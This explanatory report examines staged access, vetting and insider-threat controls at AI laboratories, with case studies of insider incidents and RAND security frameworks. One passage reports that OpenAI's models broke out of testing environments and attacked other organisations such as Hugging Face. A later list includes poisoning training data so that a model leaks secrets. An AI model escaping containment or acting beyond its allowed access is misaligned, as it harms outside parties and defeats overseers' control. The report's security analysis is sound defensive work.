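# Graduated compute access and vetting of new researchers at AI research organisations

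## What graduated access is and what it is meant to prevent

Graduated access gives a researcher permissions in defined stages, each with its own conditions, rather than all at once on the first day. At an AI organisation, the permissions cover computers, code, data and trained models. The conditions can concern the researcher's identity, history and outside ties, or the work that colleagues have seen the researcher do. The strictest version starts with a theory-only role, in which the newcomer reads, reasons and writes but may not run experiments on the organisation's machines.

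The main purpose of graduated access is to prevent unsanctioned experiments, which are training runs, model modifications or tests that the organisation has not approved, whatever the motive. How far staged permissions can prevent such an experiment depends on what the experimenter would need to run it.

### What a researcher works with

The behaviour of a modern AI model comes from its weights, a very large set of numbers. During training, computers process large amounts of data and adjust the weights a little at a time to improve the model's output. A researcher who wants to build a better or safer model starts by turning an idea into code. The researcher also needs data to train the model, often the weights of an existing model to start from, and compute, the processing power that trains and runs models. Engineers measure compute in chip-hours or total arithmetic operations.

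Turning an idea into a trained system takes compute, which is expensive for the largest systems. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimate of thousands of GPU-years for GPT-4 alone. A GPU is the type of chip that does most of this work, and one GPU-year is 8,760 chip-hours. A researcher with an allowance of 1,000 chip-hours a month, a figure chosen only for illustration, would need 730 years to accumulate 1,000 GPU-years. Chips and methods have improved since GPT-4, so reaching the same ability takes fewer chip-hours today, but a modest allowance is still far too small to train a frontier model, meaning one at or beyond the level of the best existing models. Compute, unlike ideas, is also easy to ration, because the organisation owns the machines, has logs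 of their use, and can block jobs through the scheduling software.

This argument is weaker for people who already have a model's weights. They don't have to pay for training, and RAND estimated that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). Altering a finished model also takes far less compute than training one from scratch. Limiting compute therefore protects well against someone who wants to build a powerful new model but poorly against someone who wants to misuse or modify an existing one, so access to weights needs separate controls.

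### The malicious, the careless and the well-meant

People run unapproved experiments for different reasons, and a measure that stops one sort of person may do nothing about another.

Some insiders mean harm or work for someone who does. An insider is anyone with authorised access, including interns and contractors. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) describe insiders who misuse, copy or maliciously modify a company's internal models, possibly with a foreign government or criminal organisation. They note that "helpful-only" models, internal versions without the public product's safety filters, substantially raise the potential for misuse. Sabotage is among the outcomes they fear most. An insider could poison the data or corrupt the training code used for the next generation of models. Such sabotage need not show up as unusual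 compute use, because poisoned data does its damage inside a training run that management has approved. Preventing it therefore depends on controlling who may change code and data, and who reviews the changes.

Carelessness is probably far more common, if national security work is any guide. Steve Kelly, a retired FBI special agent, said in a fireside chat, *Control & Computer Security*, that most minor security violations are "just people trying to get the job done". In AI, investigators from the firm Gladstone AI had learned of individuals running experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision, according to The Washington Times (2024). This account is second-hand, more than two years old, and includes no count. A compute quota (a cap on what one person or project may use in a period) on the company's cluster has no effect on work done on a laptop. According to the speaker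 in another talk, *Security*, developers sometimes still kept model weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expected the practice to shrink. Where it persists, a careless experimenter has both the model and a machine to run it on.

A well-meant breach comes from someone who knows the rule and thinks it is wrong. A safety researcher might suspect that a new model has a dangerous ability, fail to get a test approved, and run it anyway. Ignored warnings can cause the frustration behind such a decision. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times article from September 2026 that also ran in Business Standard, reports that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible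 to keep the release on schedule, and the employees said that no new security protocols followed. A less patient colleague with compute access could have run an unapproved test instead of sending an email.

The obvious remedy is to give staff a legitimate way to object. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026) tells staff to speak up about anything that "feels off", offers anonymous reporting and forbids retaliation. Such a policy removes the excuse for a well-meant breach only if somebody acts on the concerns staff raise.

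The same episode shows a limit of graduated access. OpenAI's models later broke out of the company's own testing environments and attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Limiting a newcomer's compute would have made no difference, because the fault lay in how OpenAI ran experiments it had approved.

Delaney and colleagues sort the evidence on insider threats into means, motive and opportunity. Staged permissions mostly limit opportunity, while vetting, which checks a person's identity, history, ties and conduct, addresses motive. Vetting may catch a malicious applicant, but it will find little in someone who is merely hasty, and less in someone conscientious. Hasty researchers need supervision and limits that the machines enforce, and conscientious ones need a prompt answer from whoever made a rule when they question it. The best reason for applying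 the early limits to everyone, including the great majority who would never have caused trouble, is that an organisation cannot know on the first day which of these people it has hired.

### Theft is a separate problem

Someone may be able to steal a secret without running an experiment or using any compute. RAND remarked that a model's architecture, the structure engineers fix before training begins, is small enough to leave the building "in the mind of an engineer". *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the methods and design knowledge that improve AI systems: a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass some of them on. The paper's central defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold a complete secret and only those who need a part can reach it. When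 OpenAI parted with three researchers in the autumn of 2026, it accused them of handling sensitive information outside its procedures, not of running any experiment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

An organisation can monitor for the theft of model weights, or slow it down, in ways it can't with the theft of an idea, because frontier models run to terabytes. RAND recommends that staff access the weights only through software that lets them use a model without being able to copy it.

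A newcomer in a theory-only role who has no compute cannot run an unsanctioned experiment on the company's cluster, but is well placed to steal methods if they sit in design meetings and read internal papers. If theft is the main worry, withholding compute while leaving every document open would guard against the wrong risk.

### The four stages

A graduated system can have any number of steps. Four are enough to show the logic:

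1. **Theory only.** The researcher reads, reasons, writes and discusses, and submits no jobs to the organisation's machines.
2. **Small supervised compute.** The researcher runs limited experiments on small models. A supervisor approves each one beforehand and sees the results.
3. **Independent compute under a quota.** The researcher chooses the experiments, up to a cap for each period.
4. **Frontier weights and large runs.** The researcher works with the most capable models and can propose runs on a large share of the cluster. Sensitive actions need two-person approval, the consent of a second authorised person.

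New researchers first get access to the resources where a mistake or deliberate misuse could do the least damage. A bad experiment on a small model wastes some chip-hours, while a bad change to a frontier model can affect products and the training of later models.

No laboratory has published these four stages as its own rule, and the highest stages have the most support. RAND lists approval by more than one party among the measures for sensitive operations involving model weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes something close to the boundary between the third and fourth stages. Training, fine-tuning and any other work that touches the most sensitive weights directly would take place inside isolated "weight enclaves", where only tested and signed code could run. Experiments that AI models carry out as part of automated research would run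 outside the enclaves, in confined environments. The draft also sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, with deeper vetting at each successive level. It is a preliminary version and addresses the security that laboratories may need by 2028 or 2029.

The middle stages address a complaint that staff have made. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relayed a July 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had tightened its control of sensitive information and its vetting of staff. One person familiar with the new policies told the newspaper, "You either had everything or nothing," as quoted in Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. The company has since refined the approach. A system with only those two settings pushes managers to grant everything, because a researcher with no access cannot do the job.

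### Least privilege and the security levels

Graduated access borrows from least privilege, an older rule in computer security that no one should have more access than their task requires. Kelly gave the example of a person working on a particular model, who does not need the personnel files, the financial data or the ability to walk into an off-site server farm. Under least privilege, even a trusted veteran of ten years gets no access to an unrelated project. Graduated access also depends on who the person is, and it may deny a newcomer something the task requires. A theory-only stage does this whenever the research question is empirical, so it needs a justification beyond least privilege.

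RAND's scale of five security levels roughly measures how well an organisation is protected. A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can probably stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals. SL3 covers cybercrime syndicates and insiders, SL4 the standard operations of the leading state-backed groups, and SL5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve. RAND includes least privilege from SL1 but leaves insiders out of the threat model until SL3, even though it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. An organisation can therefore fully meet the SL2 benchmark while having done little to protect against its own staff. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed on how many people should be able to access the model weights. Some thought security was impossible unless the number fell to the low tens, while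 others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

These levels measure only resistance to the theft of weights. RAND's work on the research environment concentrated on research with large trained models and left aside research on smaller ones. The second stage of the ladder belongs to the research it left aside. An organisation can have a high security level and still have loose control over what junior staff may run.

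### Access at the laboratories in 2026

The most detailed public account of who can see what inside an AI research organisation is about OpenAI. It comes from *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that it had stored most of its code in a single shared repository, or "monorepo". Anybody who could open the code could also see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The density of the repository may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now sift through that much material. The sources also said that OpenAI had in the past kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and Slack, a workplace chat service.

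OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo does not contain all of its code, and contains neither the weights nor the critical details of its models. The two accounts are compatible, and together they suggest that OpenAI guarded its weights more closely than its methods. Those priorities make sense for preventing misuse of a finished model, but not for preventing the theft of ideas.

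OpenAI has been tightening access since the summer. In August, the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security infrastructure, a source told Reuters. That month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stronger isolation for research jobs that execute untrusted code and a reduction in standing privileges, which are permissions that stay open even when the holder isn't using them. The company made these changes because of what its models had done at Hugging Face, but reducing standing privileges also restricts human researchers.

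Other barriers are physical. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation from November. OpenAI walls off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles, and sets different access rules for private and public meeting rooms. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has hired former US intelligence staff into "internal risk" jobs to monitor its employees, and told the newspaper that it vets personnel strictly, controls access and monitors for insider risk.

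These measures all divide people by project, building or role. None widens a new researcher's permissions based on time and observed conduct. A theory-only stage for new staff remains a design option that no AI laboratory has publicly said it uses. The closest published example of graduated access applies to customers. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI grades outside users' access to its models' hacking-related abilities on the principle that "the more powerful or permissive the capability, the stronger the vetting".

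## What insiders have done with the access they held

No laboratory is known to run a theory-only stage, so there is no track record to judge one by. The best substitute is a short list of incidents in which an insider did something to an AI system, or with a research computer, without the organisation's approval. Asking which stage or check would have stopped each incident is a crude test, because it relies on hindsight and incomplete accounts, but it gives some idea of where a rule about compute would help and where it would not.

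The list can't be used to estimate how often such incidents happen. In three of the four best-documented AI cases, the company gave an explanation only after the matter had surfaced on social media, and a laboratory that catches a problem privately has little reason to publicise it. The list also omits the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which arose in an authorised safety test (Axios, *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*), and the dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

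### Interference with training at ByteDance

The South China Morning Post reported that in August 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, dismissed an intern for "maliciously interfering" with a model training task. The case drew wide attention only in October, when posts about it spread on Chinese social media. According to Fortune (2024), the posts said a trainee had injected code into a group of GPU machines and altered their parameters, causing up to $10 million in damage. Some said the trainee had sat through meetings about the problem "pretending to be clueless".

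ByteDance's own account is milder. The company sued the intern, a doctoral student named Tian Keyu, in a Beijing district court that November. According to TechNode (2024), it claimed that Tian had tampered with code in June and July out of dissatisfaction with how the company allocated resources. ByteDance said the tampering disrupted a research project in its commercialisation technology team but did not affect official projects or other business. It sought 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Chinese companies often sue their employees, but a suit of this size against an intern is unusual, according to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024).

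Neither figure deserves much confidence. The larger one comes from social media, and the milder account from a company with customers to reassure. The allegation against Tian is also ByteDance's, not a court's finding. But if the posts are even roughly right about the method, the intern needed to be able to change code and settings on machines running other people's work, and did not need a large allocation of chips.

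### Two edits to Grok's instructions

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, runs with a system prompt, as other chatbots do. This is text that the developer places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. Changing it alters the chatbot's behaviour for every user at once, and requires permission to publish the new version but no training or chip-hours.

In February 2025, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, found a new line in the prompt for xAI's chatbot, Grok: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." They could find it because xAI makes Grok's prompts public, as Fortune (2025) explained. The line also appeared in Grok's displayed reasoning when it answered a question about the biggest source of disinformation on X. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI and its head of engineering, confirmed that the line was real and that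 the company had removed it. He wrote that an employee had added it without asking anyone, thinking it "would help".

In a post that The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) reproduced, Babuschkin wrote that the employee had come from OpenAI and "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". In another post, he wished the person had "talked to me or asked for confirmation before pushing the change". If his account is accurate, this is the clearest case on record of a recent hire using access too early. Some doubt is reasonable, since the edit shielded the company's owner from criticism and an unnamed newcomer was a convenient person to blame. But even in Babuschkin's account, xAI's systems allowed one person to change the behaviour of a public product alone, and the company relied on that person to ask first.

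It happened again three months later. In the early hours of 14 May 2025, Grok began telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, including users who had asked about something else. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt. It named nobody and, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, did not say what had happened to the staff involved. This time there was a rule, but the company said in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". It promised further checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review. A review that employees can bypass will stop those who forget the rule and perhaps those in a hurry, but not anyone who has decided to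 go ahead.

### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind the television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Less than two weeks later, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company, for allegedly planting it. He had joined in July 2025, about fourteen months before the recorder was found, according to Kanchwala's *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (2026).

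The criminal complaint describes the method in detail. Alfozan had no authority to enter the room, which regularly hosted talks on unpublished research and product plans. OpenAI concluded that the recorder had been there since about 28 September. The room had no camera then, but others in the building had recorded him near the room half a dozen times that month, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The company then installed a camera in the room, and the complaint says it filmed him on 5 October coming in and checking behind the television. The same day, security staff found his bag unattended in another room with his wallet, his identification and a second recorder inside. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

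The preparation is more interesting than the device. The complaint says Alfozan used a productivity tool to ask about the company's buildings, meeting rooms, room capacities and calendars. According to a court filing that AsiaOne described, he also used an AI tool meant for employees to look for internal documents on executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to learn which of them were likely to meet Saudi ministers. None of this required special permissions. An assistant that can search a company's documents for any employee is itself a form of access, and a newcomer could easily have it on the first day while waiting months for any compute time.

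The former OpenAI engineer is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, and no court has ruled on the charge. It is unclear why he might have wanted the recordings. Prosecutors stress his extensive contact with Saudi officials, and he was in regular touch with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. In November a judge released him on $1 million bail, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. On 25 November prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, and a hearing was due on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

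### Borrowed supercomputers and unsupervised laptops

The cases in which insiders wanted the compute itself are older and come from outside the AI companies. In February 2014, The Harvard Crimson reported that somebody had been mining dogecoin, a cryptocurrency, on Odyssey, Harvard's shared research cluster. Mining means running large numbers of calculations in return for newly issued coins, so free use of a cluster is worth money. Harvard permanently barred the person from all its research computing.

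A case from the same year is closer to an unsanctioned experiment. The inspector general of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic science, reported that a researcher had used more than $150,000 worth of supercomputer time at two universities to produce bitcoins worth $8,000 to $10,000. The researcher said he had been running tests, but neither university had authorised any.

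In February 2018, Russia's security service detained engineers at the nuclear weapons centre in Sarov, a closed city, for trying to mine bitcoin on its supercomputer. Mining needs an internet connection, and the machine was supposed to stay offline. The BBC relayed Russian reports that the attempt to connect it had alerted the centre's security department. Russian courts later convicted three men.

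In 2024, Gladstone AI heard that staff at AI laboratories were taking their laptops to the nearest Starbucks and running experiments there, its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, told The Washington Times. No one is known to have gained anything from the practice. The firm had interviewed insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other laboratories, in coordination with the US State Department, which pointed out that the firm's assessment did not represent the government's views. The account cannot be checked because the investigators, to protect their sources, would not attribute any practice to a particular laboratory. Gladstone also judged security "far lower" at smaller laboratories.

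### Which measure would have stopped them

The table assesses each case against four measures. "Enforced approval" means two-person approval built into the software, so that nobody can skip it. The entries are judgements based on the public accounts, and a fuller investigation could change several of them.

| Case | Theory-only stage | Compute quota | Enforced approval | Vetting at hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
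| ByteDance intern, 2024 | Yes, while it lasted | No | Probably | Unlikely |
| Grok, February 2025 | Yes, if it also barred edits to products | No | Yes | Unlikely |
| Grok, May 2025 | Depends on who did it | No | Yes | Unknown |
| OpenAI recorder, 2026 | No | No | No | Possibly |
| University mining, 2014 | Only for a newcomer | Would have limited the loss | Probably | Unlikely |
| Sarov, 2018 | Only for a newcomer | Would have limited the loss | Probably | No |
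| Laptop experiments, 2024 | Not by itself | No | Only if the models could not leave the company's systems | Unlikely |

The quota would have helped least, because it would have mattered only in the mining cases. Even there, a researcher could have used a legitimate allowance to mine coins until it ran out. At ByteDance, the intern allegedly did harm by spoiling other people's jobs, so the extent of the harm didn't depend on the intern's own share of the machines. The Grok edits and the recorder needed no meaningful compute.

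These cases are not quite a fair test of the quota, because it mainly guards against someone training a substantial model in secret, and none of these people tried to. Perhaps nobody has. The obstacles may already be high enough to discourage attempts, in which case the quota is partly responsible for the absence of incidents. The public record can't show whether this is so.

A theory-only stage looks better, but its effect depends heavily on its wording. A rule that only barred newcomers from running experiments on the organisation's machines would arguably still let them edit a chatbot's prompt, since nobody would call that an experiment and it doesn't run on a research cluster. The rule would also have to restrict changes to shared code, training data, configuration files and the prompts of live products. With that addition, it would probably have prevented the February edit, assuming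 the employee was as new as Babuschkin implied. It would also have kept the ByteDance intern away from the training code for as long as the stage lasted. However, interns tend to stay briefly and come to run experiments, so applying the full stage to them would leave little reason to hire them.

The theory stage would have been useless against the recorder. Fourteen months is longer than any such stage an employer could expect a researcher to accept, and the act required only a badge and a few minutes alone. Ordinary measures would have helped: a lock on the door, a camera inside, and an internal search tool that does not answer questions about executives' travel for people who have no part in planning it. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers called for tighter limits on employees' access to sensitive information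 after the arrest.

Enforced approval has the best record of the four. It would have stopped both Grok edits unless the second person had agreed to them, and it would have required a colleague to approve the ByteDance intern's changes to the shared code. It also applies equally to long-serving staff and newcomers. Its weakness is that it depends on careful review. A reviewer who approves forty changes a day may approve the next one without checking it properly, and a careful saboteur will make a malicious edit look routine. The equivalent for compute is approval of individual jobs. A reviewer might well have noticed a dogecoin miner, because it would not have looked like research for long.

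Vetting is the hardest measure to judge, because the people it stops never appear on a list like this one. The accused had all passed whatever checks their employers made. Staff at a Russian nuclear weapons centre would have needed state clearance, which did not prevent the Sarov engineers' misconduct. The ByteDance intern had an excellent scientific record, and in December 2024 a paper on image generation with Tian as first author won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. A hiring committee would have seen his talent but could not have foreseen a later quarrel over resources. The OpenAI case is the one in which a check of outside ties might have found something, but only if the ties existed when he was hired or somebody checked again later.

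### Length of service

The research on insiders gives little support to the idea that newcomers are the greater risk, at least for deliberate harm. A system that restricts newcomers seems to assume that they are.

Much of the evidence comes from CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has collected insider cases since the early 2000s. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), produced with the US Secret Service, examined 49 incidents of computer sabotage. Most of the saboteurs had held technical jobs, and 59% were former employees or contractors at the time of the attack. A bad event at work, often a dismissal, had set off most of the attacks. Most of the saboteurs had received administrator or other privileged access when they were hired. This gives some support to staged permissions, but the attacks followed grievances rather than clustering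 soon after hiring.

Other kinds of insider crime happen even later in a person's employment. In CERT's study of 80 fraud cases, mostly in American financial firms (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012), offenders had worked for their employer for more than five years on average before the fraud began, and the fraud lasted an average of almost 32 months before anyone detected it. In CERT's cases of stolen intellectual property, the thieves often took the material within about a month of leaving. An employer worried about the theft of research methods should therefore watch the last weeks of a job at least as closely as the first.

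These figures cover only people who offended, so they do not give the risk per employee, which a rule about newcomers needs. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, 200 of them in their first year, and ten incidents, three of them caused by first-year staff. The rate is 3 in 200, or 1.5%, among newcomers and 7 in 800, or about 0.9%, among everyone else, so a newcomer is about 1.7 times as likely to cause an incident. A study could therefore find that most offenders were long-serving staff even if newcomers posed the greater risk. Long-serving staff also usually have more access, so some of the harm they do reflects what they can reach rather than how they have changed.

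It is also unclear how closely bank tellers and system administrators of twenty years ago resemble AI researchers. A fraudster needs time to learn where the controls are weak, but a researcher with an AI assistant that can read the whole code base may need much less time.

The stronger case for early limits is that an employer knows less about newcomers and they know less about its rules, not that they are worse people. The February edit to Grok fits this well. According to Babuschkin, the employee meant to help and had not yet learned to ask first. A few months of supervised work would address that sort of error, but would do much less about a resentful employee in their fourth year who has passed every stage and holds the organisation's most dangerous permissions.

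Early limits may themselves cause some resentment. In *The "Big Picture" of Insider IT Sabotage* (2008), the CERT researchers Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak traced most sabotage to unmet expectations. The employee had counted on a promotion, a bonus or a certain freedom in using the employer's systems, and did not get it or lost it. Sanctions then often made matters worse. ByteDance's allegation is similar, since the intern's supposed grievance was about the allocation of resources, which at an AI laboratory largely means compute. A company that tells a gifted recruit to wait for chips creates an expectation about when the wait will end. If the date slips without explanation, or a colleague hired the same week gets access sooner, the company has given a motive to someone who may not have had one before.

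## Theory-only work as the first stage

A theory-only stage has to give a new researcher enough real work to justify a salary. With no published rule to copy, an organisation would have to build the stage from research that needs no compute. The researcher can do mathematical work, such as proving that a training method cannot fail in a certain way or finding a case in which it does. They can also survey what other groups have tried and write up where the results conflict, design experiments for other people to run, and check colleagues' finished experiments for errors.

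A good experiment plan is hard to write. It states the hypothesis, the model size, the data, the estimated chip-hours, the result that would count against the hypothesis, and the conditions for stopping the run early. It should also cover what could go wrong if the experiment succeeded, for instance if the model became much better at hacking. A supervisor could test a newcomer's analysis by asking them to predict the results of a few past experiments without seeing them, then comparing the predictions with what happened. The supervisor would probably learn more about the newcomer's judgement this way than from a month of meetings.

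During this stage the newcomer could not submit jobs to the cluster, train or modify a model, open any weights, or change shared code, training data or the prompts of live products. Small programs are harder to classify. A theorist may want to plot a colleague's data, or check a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step. Neither takes much compute. A list of permitted programs would work better than a ban on running code, because a ban would deprive professional theorists of tools that mathematics undergraduates have.

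A colleague with compute access has to run the newcomer's experiments. If the colleague runs whatever the newcomer sends, the newcomer effectively has compute access too. The colleague should therefore read the code, understand the purpose of the experiment, and take responsibility for the result.

At least two people would need to oversee this stage. A senior researcher in the same field would judge the work, and somebody responsible for security would decide which documents the newcomer may open. One person doing both jobs would be tempted to give the newcomer access to more documents whenever the project fell behind.

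The right length for a theory-only stage depends on its purpose. If it is meant to cover the time a background check takes, it can end when the check does. If it is meant to show colleagues how the newcomer reasons, one to three months is probably enough for a few serious pieces of written work. A much longer stage risks the sort of resentment that CERT found behind many cases of sabotage. The organisation should set the end date before the person starts, and say what will happen if the check is late.

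### Precedents from secret work

The closest established practice to this stage is in American government work. People who need a security clearance can wait weeks, months or occasionally years for a decision, according to ClearanceJobs' *Working on Unclassified Work While Waiting for Clearance to Be Adjudicated* (2026). Employers often give them unclassified work in the meantime, if there is any. One person described being offered a job at a national laboratory that required a Q clearance, which the US Department of Energy grants for work with nuclear secrets. The employer had mentioned that unclassified work would be available.

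A theory-only stage at an AI company would only partly resemble the national laboratory's practice. The laboratory keeps new hires away from secrets and gives them unclassified problems to work on, whereas the AI company would keep them away from its computers but might still leave them with easy access to its secrets.

Earlier writers on trust in AI projects also worried more about secrets than about machines. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) lists what a trustworthy project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would need. AGI is AI at least as capable as people across most kinds of thinking. Eliezer Yudkowsky is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies how to keep such systems under control. He wrote the document in November 2017, but it was not published until 2022.

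Two of the six dimensions concern secrecy. "Closure" is a project's ability to keep its research from getting out, and "opsec" (operational security) is its ability to prevent theft. A project with token closure only allows staff not to publish if they prefer not to. One with adequate closure withholds information from every member who doesn't need it. The lowest grade of opsec requires only that strangers can't wander through the building. The adequate grade requires screening all members as for a government clearance and keeping the code on machines cut off from outside networks.

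Yudkowsky also argued that if a project relying on non-disclosure agreements merges with one that screens its staff deeply, the combined project has unscreened people in the building and earns the lower grade. Applied to hiring, this argues against starting newcomers on theory-only work before their vetting is finished. One unscreened newcomer with free access to the documents would lower the whole project's grade, however few chips that person could use. The argument depends on how much damage leaked ideas can do. Yudkowsky expected that, with the key ideas and lessons of a careful project, somebody else could build a catastrophically dangerous AGI with a tenth of the labour. He did not explain how he arrived at that figure.

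A year after he wrote this, MIRI adopted a secrecy rule of its own. Nate Soares (2018) announced in *2018 Update* that most of the institute's results would stay internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, even though much of MIRI's work was abstract theory with no immediate practical use. His main reason was that nobody could predict which theoretical results about controlling AI would also help to build more powerful AI.

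He explained the difficulty with two comparisons. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with guaranteed upper and lower bounds, makes calculations more reliable but no faster. A similar result about AI would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. A result like that might speed up dangerous work years later. Someone who discovers a new result may be unable to tell which of the two kinds it is.

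Soares conceded that secrecy would make it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers, because MIRI would have fewer chances to try out collaborations. MIRI also got to know candidates by running four-and-a-half-day workshops for computer scientists and by taking on six interns and 30 fellows in the summer of 2018. An organisation that can observe people this way before hiring them has less need for a probationary stage afterwards.

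Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares proposed withholding compute from new staff. In fact, MIRI's new research involved building software to test ideas, and it was looking for engineers.

### What the stage could achieve

Withholding compute prevents the main harms that graduated access is meant to guard against. A newcomer without access to model weights, permission to run jobs or the right to change shared code cannot train a secret model on the company's cluster, corrupt a colleague's run or strip the safeguards from a finished model. This holds whatever the newcomer's motive, even when no supervisor is watching.

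The stage also gives the employer time to complete its checks while the new researcher works. Without it, an employer that wants someone to start before then must either pay them to wait or give powerful permissions to a person it does not yet know much about. If a check then turns up something serious, the employer has to find out what the person did with those permissions. A researcher who has done only theory will have left no code or trained models that the employer needs to investigate.

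Theory-only work may appeal to research managers mainly because it lets them see how a newcomer thinks about risk before a mistake can do any harm. It is a warning sign if the newcomer plans to start with the largest model available when a small one would answer the question, or treats the safety review as a formality. A supervisor can return such a plan with questions and see whether the next one is better. No employer has published a test of whether this works, and managers could do much the same with plans for small supervised experiments.

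### What a theorist can take away

The most serious problem with a theory-only stage is that researchers can remember what they have read after a company cancels their logins. The RAND researchers Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the fullest account of this problem. The algorithmic insights they want to protect include techniques for training a model, improving it afterwards and running it efficiently.

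Such knowledge can save a great deal of compute. For language models released between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that acquired all of two years' progress could reach the same level with about an eighth of the compute. A real thief would get only some of that progress, and would still need engineers and chips to use it. Stolen methods take longer to use than stolen weights, but they can improve every model the thief later trains.

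Insights are also harder to guard than weights, because the same insight may exist in code, design documents, chat messages and the memory of everyone who worked on it. Its security depends partly on how complex it is, how many people need it and whether outsiders can infer it from how the finished product behaves. Even a very important insight can be easy to leak. The attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design most modern language models use, is simple enough that someone could learn it by overhearing a phone call.

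Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, meaning ways in which an attacker could obtain an insight. They took 38 from RAND's earlier work on weights and added six:

- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance from inside it
- reading over someone's shoulder
- learning from former employees
- elicitation, in which someone draws a secret out of an employee during a seemingly ordinary conversation
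- poisoned training data that makes a model later copy secrets to a place where the thief can reach them

None of the six attacks requires the attacker to have a compute allowance at the company. Even the poisoning attack uses a training run that the company pays for.

Newcomers doing theory-only work would be especially exposed to elicitation because they may not yet know which technical details are secret. The stage would also suit an agent whom an intelligence service had trained to be a strong applicant (a method the researchers call candidate placement), since the agent would be content to spend three months reading.

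The list draws on published cases and the opinions of 20 experts RAND consulted in 2025. Most of the experts came from security, and RAND listed only one with expertise in AI research. They strongly agreed that people, more than software flaws, are the main danger to insights, though this is their considered judgement rather than a count of thefts.

### Five levels of protection for ideas

The framework has five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. Each is meant to stop attackers of the corresponding rank on RAND's scale and includes the measures of the levels below. The framework's example is a fictional Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how a colleague's secret training recipe depends on that data.

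| Level | Attackers it should stop | How it separates knowledge | What Dr. Chen receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | No separation among staff | The full recipe, from a repository open to any employee |
| ISL2 | Professional opportunists | Managers share sensitive work only with those who need it | A summary, after her manager asks the other team |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Code-named compartments with access lists, their own non-disclosure agreements and monitored transfers | A sanitised summary through a logged channel, which raises an alert the first time |
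| ISL4 | Leading state-backed groups in standard operations | Separate encryption keys for each compartment | A summary marked as her copy, after two people approve it |
| ISL5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers | A summary on removable media, from people whose names she does not know |

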